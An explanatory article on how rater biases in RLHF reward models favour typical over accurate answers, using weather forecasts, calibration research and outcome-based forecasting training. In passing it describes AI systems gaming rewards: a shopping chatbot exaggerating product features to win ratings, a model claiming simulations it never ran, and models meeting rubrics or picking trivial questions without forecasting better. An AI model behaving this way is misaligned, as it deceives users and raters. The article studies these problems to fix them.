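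Asking only about accuracy can change the result, even with the same raters and the same options. In the second cups experiment, students said which strategy would earn more and which they would use. 78% recognised the better strategy, but only 66% said they would use it. Training a reward model on the second answer instead of the first would cut the score gap from 1.3 to 0.7.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested the wording of the question in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. People compared two paths that a vehicle took across a map while winning and losing points. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should make people count the points won along the path. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The distinction between outcomes and decision-making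 matters for forecasts too, because a good forecast can fail through bad luck.

The question about outcomes moved choices slightly in the intended direction, but the effect of the question about decisions could have been chance. Each group had only nine people. In a follow-up with random events on the map, one new question clearly moved people towards a standard the researchers had not intended. Teaching people how to apply a standard worked better, but only the simpler of two standards carried over when they rated a different kind of map. The researchers suspect that the harder standard tired people out.

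Developers can also collect a separate score for correctness. The raters for *HelpSteer2* gave one, but it correlated very strongly with their helpfulness ratings, more so than in the original HelpSteer. Either the raters judged helpfulness almost entirely by correctness, or a single impression determined both scores. Hosking and colleagues found signs of the second. Their crowd workers reported more factual errors in an answer when it was shown with the wrong question, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the question.

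Checking for errors first may still help. Crowd workers who did so gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than those of people who judged only quality. Part of the difference may arise because the first group's scores were compared with its own error reports. The checks doubled the cost of rating each pair of answers.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter form. Raters see a reference answer and judge correctness first. They consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break a tie, and they can say that both answers are bad. The researchers used this form to audit answers but did not test whether it improves ratings.

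### Two forms for the ten-day forecast

Suppose that raters compare the all-sun forecast with the mixed one on two different forms. The first form asks only which forecast they prefer. The second tells them that 70% of days at this time of year are sunny, and asks two questions:

1. Which forecast will probably get more days right?
2. Which forecast gives a better idea of how many days will be rainy?

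Suppose half the raters using the first form choose by resemblance, 30% work out which forecast gets more days right, and 20% pick at random. Suppose also that 78% of raters using the second form answer each question correctly, the same share as in the cups experiment.

| | First form | Second form, days right | Second form, number of rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose sun every day | 40% | 78% | 22% |
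| Choose seven sunny, three rainy | 60% | 22% | 78% |
| Higher score | Mixed, by 0.4 | All-sun, by 1.3 | Mixed, by 1.3 |

With the first form, a developer would train the model to give everyone the mixed forecast. With the second form, the developer could use the first score for people choosing a day for a picnic and the second score for farmers who need to know the total. Adding the two scores would cancel them out, so the developer has to know what the user wants. The second form also takes longer to fill in, and someone has to look up the odds.

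### Showing a record of many forecasts

A long enough record of past forecasts can show raters which forecaster is more accurate, which a single forecast can't. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain each day, and one forecaster always predicts sun while another predicts rain on three random days in every ten. The first has a 78% chance of getting more days right than the second over 10 days, 90% over 30 days and 98% over 100.

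Fei and Dietvorst's 20-round die experiment gave participants a short record of both methods by showing them the roll, both guesses and their own bonus after each choice. Fei compares the first five choices with the last five. Being more accurate multiplied the odds that people would choose a method by 1.5 in the first five and by 1.9 in the last five, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Copying the die more closely multiplied the odds by 1.6 both times.

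However, participants could learn very little from 20 rolls. The better method's average error was only 0.13 smaller, so it would earn more over 20 rolls 58% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take nearly 800 rolls. The experiment shows that a short record doesn't remove the preference for copying, but a table of results from thousands of rolls might have had a larger effect.

A record also has to show what matters to the user. Most of Dietvorst's participants chose a model for its exact hits even though it earned them less money, so when large misses would harm the user, the record should show how large they were.

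Raters often compare two answers from the same model, and records are less useful for choosing between them because both answers have the same record. Raters would need separate records for different kinds of answer, such as forecasts that name the rainy days and forecasts that don't.

### Making an accurate method look more like the event

Fei and Dietvorst tried to use the preference for copying instead of removing it. They asked 402 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to use each of four methods of predicting the roll of a seven-sided die. Two of the methods start by rolling such a die ten times. One then predicts the whole number closest to the average roll, and the other predicts the number that would have earned the most over the ten rolls.

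| Method | Likelihood of use | How closely it copies the event |
|---|---|---|
| Roll ten times, guess the average | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| Roll ten times, guess the best earner | 3.52 | 3.24 |
| Roll once, guess the result | 3.12 | 3.54 |
| Always guess 4 | 2.78 | 2.44 |

Guessing the average of ten rolls gives an average error of about 1.78, almost as low as always guessing 4. The method people preferred therefore captures nearly 90% of the possible gain in accuracy over a single roll. People also rated both ten-roll methods above the single roll, even though they considered the single roll the closest copy, so they weren't judging by resemblance alone.

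These participants only imagined being paid, and they rated methods rather than forecasts. An AI system could do something similar by simulating the weather many times and reporting how often each day was sunny. As Fei points out, weather forecasters already use simulations, so describing their forecasts this way would be accurate.

But a description can make a forecast more appealing without making it more accurate. Fei suggests that developers of a navigation app could give a minor role to factors that don't improve its predictions, so that they can advertise that the app considers those factors. A language model trained on raters' approval could similarly learn to describe simulations it never ran, so raters would need proof that the simulations took place.

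### Evidence, AI verdicts and critiques

Raters may judge facts better with help from AI, but the kind of help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web and given a verdict on each sentence. The main comparison used 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about. Each group of about 72 people saw different parts of the fact-checker's work.

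People without help judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly, compared with 73.3% for those who saw the search results and quotations from sources. People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict or confidence did not do clearly better than those without help, and neither did people who saw an AI-written argument for each side.

The verdicts failed to help overall because people relied on them too much. When the fact-checker was right, people who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict answered correctly about 85% of the time, but when it was wrong, they did worse than people without help. Evidence alone improved accuracy when the fact-checker was right and didn't reduce it when the fact-checker was wrong.

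The benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round, people without help judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer made a clear difference on the difficult sentences, and showing people the fact-checker's full work with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Developers would therefore have to keep testing whether an aid still works. Checking is also slow. People rated about 14 sentences an hour in the main comparison.

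*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that preference labels matched a trusted set more often when people worked with AI. On questions with uncontroversial answers, agreement was 81% for people working without AI tools, 87% when people guided an AI system's labelling, and 93% when the system could also look up relevant examples. People also produced the trusted labels, so these figures measure agreement rather than truth.

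AI critiques have a similar weakness to AI verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but sometimes described problems that didn't exist. A useful critique of the mixed forecast would point out that nothing supports choosing days 3, 6 and 10. But a critique could object just as fluently that ten sunny days in a row are unrealistic, which would encourage raters to judge by resemblance.

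None of these studies gave raters help with forecasts, which have no reference answer to show. The nearest equivalent is to show raters the odds and tell them what the user needs to know.

### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

Raters usually judge advice before anyone acts on it, so they have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot that knew product features the customer couldn't see. If the chatbot falsely said a television had 8K resolution, the customer might be satisfied until the television arrived.

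Their remedy, hindsight simulation, uses an AI model to simulate what the customer buys and whether the product meets the customer's needs. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the chatbot. The outcome depends on the product's real features, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating them.

Liang and colleagues trained one version of a chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. They then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. They scored each decision 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

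| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, although one gave much worse advice. When asked again afterwards, they rated that one lower. But a larger language model supplied the ratings used in training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people supply them.

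Checking a forecast against the weather is less conclusive than checking whether a television has 8K resolution, because a good forecast can turn out wrong by chance. If raters saw the real weather and counted the correct days, they would prefer the all-sun forecast 78% of the time, and a reward model would score it 1.3 higher. In the other cases they would reward luck, but this would matter less as the number of forecasts grew. Raters who didn't count might still choose the mixed forecast, because real ten-day spells usually include some rain.

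Waiting for real outcomes takes ten days for this forecast and years for some others. Simulated outcomes are available at once, but a poor simulator would mislead the raters. If it simulated rain on half of all days, the two forecasts would get the same number of days right on average. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes don't give the AI a reason to deceive, because the AI's answer can't influence those mistakes. Raters would still be rewarding forecasts for matching the simulator rather than the real weather.

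### Probabilities, ranges and several candidates

The written forecast suggested earlier, with a 70% chance of sun each day and about three rainy days in all, avoids the conflict between accuracy and realism because it doesn't name the rainy days. Someone who plans each day by it will expect sun every day, as with the all-sun forecast.

On the second form, this forecast ties with the all-sun one on days right and beats it on the number of rainy days. It beats the mixed forecast on days right and ties with it on the number of rainy days. If 78% of raters recognise each advantage and raters split evenly on ties, the sum of its two scores would be 1.3 higher than either rival's. On the first form, it could still lose to a forecast that sounds more definite.

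Raters can check stated probabilities against a record. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of sun should turn out sunny. The record should also show how well the probabilities distinguish sunny days from rainy ones, which calibration doesn't measure. A forecaster who says 70% every day is calibrated, and so is one who uses the barometer from the earlier example to say 85% on some days and 55% on others. The second forecaster tells people more and has a lower expected squared error, 0.19 compared with 0.21.

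When a question asks for a total, a model can answer with a range. "Two to four rainy days" will be right 70% of the time and "one to five" 92% of the time, but raters who like precision will tend to prefer the narrower range. Developers could avoid this by asking every model for a range with a 90% chance of being right, checking that its ranges are right that often, and only then rewarding narrow ones.

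A user can also ask a model for several candidates with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. Zhang and colleagues, who studied typicality bias, call this verbalized sampling. They argue that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set that resembles the distribution the base model learned. The method needs no further training.

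It made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly did, and raised human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, and Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety. More capable models benefited more, though quality fell when a model had to produce too many candidates at once.

When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states with probabilities, California no longer made up nearly all the answers. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. This is good for variety, but a forecast needs probabilities that match how often events happen, and text may mention storms more often than they occur.

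Several candidates are useful only if together they cover much of what could happen. The five most likely exact sequences for the ten days are sun every day and any four of the sequences with a single rainy day. Together they cover less than 8% of the probability. Five candidates that give only the number of rainy days, from one to five, cover 92%.

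## Correcting the reward model and training on outcomes

Developers who have biased ratings can estimate how much a surface feature, such as length, raises an answer's score, and then subtract that amount. When the right answer eventually becomes known, they can also reward the model based on the actual outcome instead of using raters.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward model's score as the sum of an answer's true score and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus by averaging the scores the reward model has already given to answers of similar length. Suppose answers of about 100 words average 2.0 and answers of about 300 words average 2.6. A 300-word answer that scores 2.9 then outranks a 100-word answer that scores 2.5. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.3 for the longer answer and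 0.5 for the shorter one, so the shorter one ranks higher after the correction.

The method needs no new ratings, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. Huang and colleagues tested it on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Combined with a fixed penalty for length, the method raised the models' RewardBench scores by an average of 3.1 points. Correcting for the number of lists instead raised them by 1.9 points.

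Other methods change the reward model itself. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) look for neurons whose activity tracks features such as length, then suppress those neurons. They edited less than 2% of the neurons and reduced several biases at once, with no loss of performance on benchmarks. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a method that uses longer and shorter rewrites of answers to learn how the score responds to length, then chooses which biases to reduce for each new dataset. Many reward models need such correction. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many did little better than chance in hard comparisons that controlled for style.

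### A correction can create a new bias

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with RLHF and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token the model wrote. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the largest penalty.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
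| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But the model became less accurate on open questions and more confident. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models treat unhedged answers as confident. The same could happen with weather forecasts, since "Sun every day" is much shorter than a forecast that gives each day a 70% chance of sun and explains that nobody can tell which days will be rainy.

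Lamparth and colleagues also retested the method of subtracting average scores. In one test, it reduced the correlation between length and reward across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But RLHF depends only on how a reward model scores different answers to the same prompt. Among those answers, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction.

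Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or creates a new bias, even if the testers know how good each answer is. Training moves a model towards answers that score well, and these may differ from the answers in the test. They therefore recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select its answers, then checking the resulting answers for correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that its correction had succeeded.

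### Why typicality is harder to subtract

Subtracting average scores works only if the feature is unrelated to true quality. Length may roughly meet this condition, but typicality does not when typical answers are more often correct.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a forecast of "sun" to a forecast of "rain" because they know that 70% of days are sunny. The reward model scores "sun" 0.85 higher. "Sun" is also the more typical forecast, so a correction for typicality would subtract the whole 0.85 as bias. The two forecasts would then have equal rewards, and the trained model would forecast sun as often as its reference model did. If that was 70% of the time, the correction would have turned maximizing back into probability matching and made the model less accurate.

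Developers could avoid this by measuring the effect of typicality only among equally accurate answers, as the HelpSteer estimate was meant to do, or by comparing scores for the same forecast in familiar and unusual wording. But making the all-sun forecast look like a real ten-day spell would change what it predicts, so rewording can't isolate the effect of resemblance to real outcomes.

### Scoring a forecast against what happened

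The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The table applies it to days with a 70% chance of sun.

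| Stated chance of sun | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 70% every day | 0.21 |
| 50% every day | 0.25 |
| 100% every day | 0.30 |
| 100% on a random 70% of days, 0% on the rest | 0.42 |

The last row shows probability matching. Its expected score is twice that of the honest forecast, and worse than the score for forecasting 50% every day, which tells people nothing.

A simpler reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, also discourages matching, because always forecasting sun is right more often. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that rewarding correctness alone does not penalize overconfidence. A model would get the same reward for "certainly sun" as for "probably sun".

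### Calibration before and after training

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and RLHF make them less so, even when accuracy improves. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps.

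*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their fine-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. It measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its answer. The base models each gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, while the fine-tuned versions each gave 560 to 2,061. In one model, the calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 after fine-tuning.

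Fine-tuning included imitating example answers as well as training on preferences, so these figures don't isolate the effect of preferences. The researchers also followed one family of models through each stage. Imitating examples made the model less uncertain, and preference training then widened the lead of the model's favoured answer over the alternatives, even when that answer was wrong. The chat format explains only part of the change. Three fine-tuned models given the same plain prompts as their base models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models did.

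Reward models may contribute to this overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research in which reward models often favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct. But RLHF doesn't always make models more confident. When Lamparth and colleagues trained their model without a length penalty, its stated confidence stayed the same, though developers had already fine-tuned the model once.

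Some loss of calibration is a side effect of giving the most likely answer. A base model that gives "sun" a probability of 70% is well calibrated, but sampling its forecasts from those probabilities is matching. A model trained to always forecast sun gives that word a probability near 100% but is right 70% of the time, so by the measure above it is badly overconfident. It can still give users an accurate probability by writing "a 70% chance of sun", so training should score the probability that the model states.

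### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and state its confidence, q, that the answer was right. The reward was

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². A forecast of "sun" with 70% confidence therefore earns 0.49 on average, and "rain" with 30% confidence earns 0.09. The best strategy is to give the likeliest answer and be honest about how likely it is.

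Some other proper scoring rules would not work here. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. An answer with an even chance of being right then earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, if the model reports 50% confidence. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model reports zero confidence, so the model would earn more by giving the wrong answer.

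Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions whose answers required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often had to answer without enough information. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including mathematics, science and trivia.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
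|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Including the Brier score in the reward lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on similar questions and almost eliminated the calibration error. On the other sets, training on correctness alone made calibration worse, while the combined reward roughly halved the base model's error, to 0.21. That is still large, so the improvement in calibration carried over only in part to new kinds of question.

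### Training on resolved forecasting questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast real events, using 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated by software. For each question, the model read earlier news headlines and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. For the trained model, the researchers combined seven forecasts per question.

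| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a much larger model, but was still well behind the market. In simulated bets against the market, it spent $433 and made a profit of $52. Almost all of this profit came from questions where the market's forecasts were most uncertain.

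A proper scoring rule alone did not prevent overconfidence. Turtel and colleagues first used GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above average. It also divides the differences in score by their standard deviation, so a small difference on one question can count as much as a large one on another.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two attempts, stating 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the second attempt has the better Brier score by 0.01. If it doesn't, the second is worse by 0.19. Over ten such questions, stating 100% should gain 0.09 and lose 0.19, so stating 90% is better overall. But after the division, each gain is as large as the loss, so with nine gains and one loss, stating 100% comes out well ahead.

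With this algorithm, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% were, but the model sometimes wrote nonsense or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for such text. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests stopping training early to prevent extreme forecasts, and warns that such forecasts probably mean the model isn't really researching the question.

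The Brier score can also be too weak an incentive when the model has to supply the answer itself. If a model is only 5% confident in its answer, the score hardly depends on whether the answer is right. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 forecasting questions. Rewarding correctness plus the Brier score led to higher accuracy than rewarding the Brier score alone, and the Brier scores were equally good.

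### How well AI systems forecast now

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people do. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and a better score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

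Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024. The criticism is fair, but the forecasting site Metaculus gets similar results when professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. It compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best AI systems, with zero meaning equal performance. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even so, four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

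Some ForecastBench scores depend on information from other forecasters, because part of the benchmark uses questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, and participants see the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price by August 2026.

These comparisons don't show how much of the progress came from training on outcomes, because the leading systems also search for news and combine several models. But a rater who compares two forecasts from such a system will often have less information about the event than the system has, so the rater's judgment of which forecast is more likely to be right may add little.

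### Late, leaked and missing outcomes

Training on outcomes has to wait for many of them, because a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast is. Suppose each day has a 70% chance of sun, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 100%. After one day, the overconfident forecaster has the better Brier score 70% of the time. Over ten days, the honest forecaster is ahead 85% of the time, and the advantage keeps growing.

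*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on live questions as their answers come in. Its forecasts on the same 500 questions improved over eight consecutive days of training. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) discusses rewarding a model for meeting written criteria of good forecasting research. These rewards are available immediately, but they again depend on a rater, and a model could learn to meet the criteria without forecasting any better.

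Developers can avoid the wait by using past events, but the model may already know the answers. If a tenth of the test questions leaked and the model answered those perfectly, a Brier score of 0.215 would fall to 0.194 with no improvement in forecasting. That drop equals most of the gain Turtel and colleagues reported. To prevent leaks, they tested only on questions asked after every training question had resolved, and removed any whose headlines contained later information. They also trained on each question only once, because a second pass taught the model what had happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, from Metaculus, cites the risk of leaks as a reason to distrust claims that AI beats superforecasters on already resolved questions.

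Many questions never get an outcome that shows whether the answer was right. Someone who asks whether to take a job, and takes it, will find out how it goes but not how the alternative would have gone. Developers also have to choose the questions, because a model that can choose its own predictions can get a perfect score without being useful, for example by saying with certainty that July will be warmer than January.

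A model trained on outcomes also has to please its users, and most of Dietvorst's participants preferred frequent exact hits to a smaller squared error. If developers simply add an outcome score to a reward model's score, the raters' preferences can easily outweigh the outcomes. Suppose three in four raters prefer "certainly sun" to "a 70% chance of sun". The first answer would get a reward model score 1.1 higher, while the second would do better on the Brier score by only 0.09. The developer would have to give the Brier score more than 12 times as much weight just to cancel the raters' preference. It would be simpler to let outcomes determine the probability and ask raters only to compare wordings of the same forecast.
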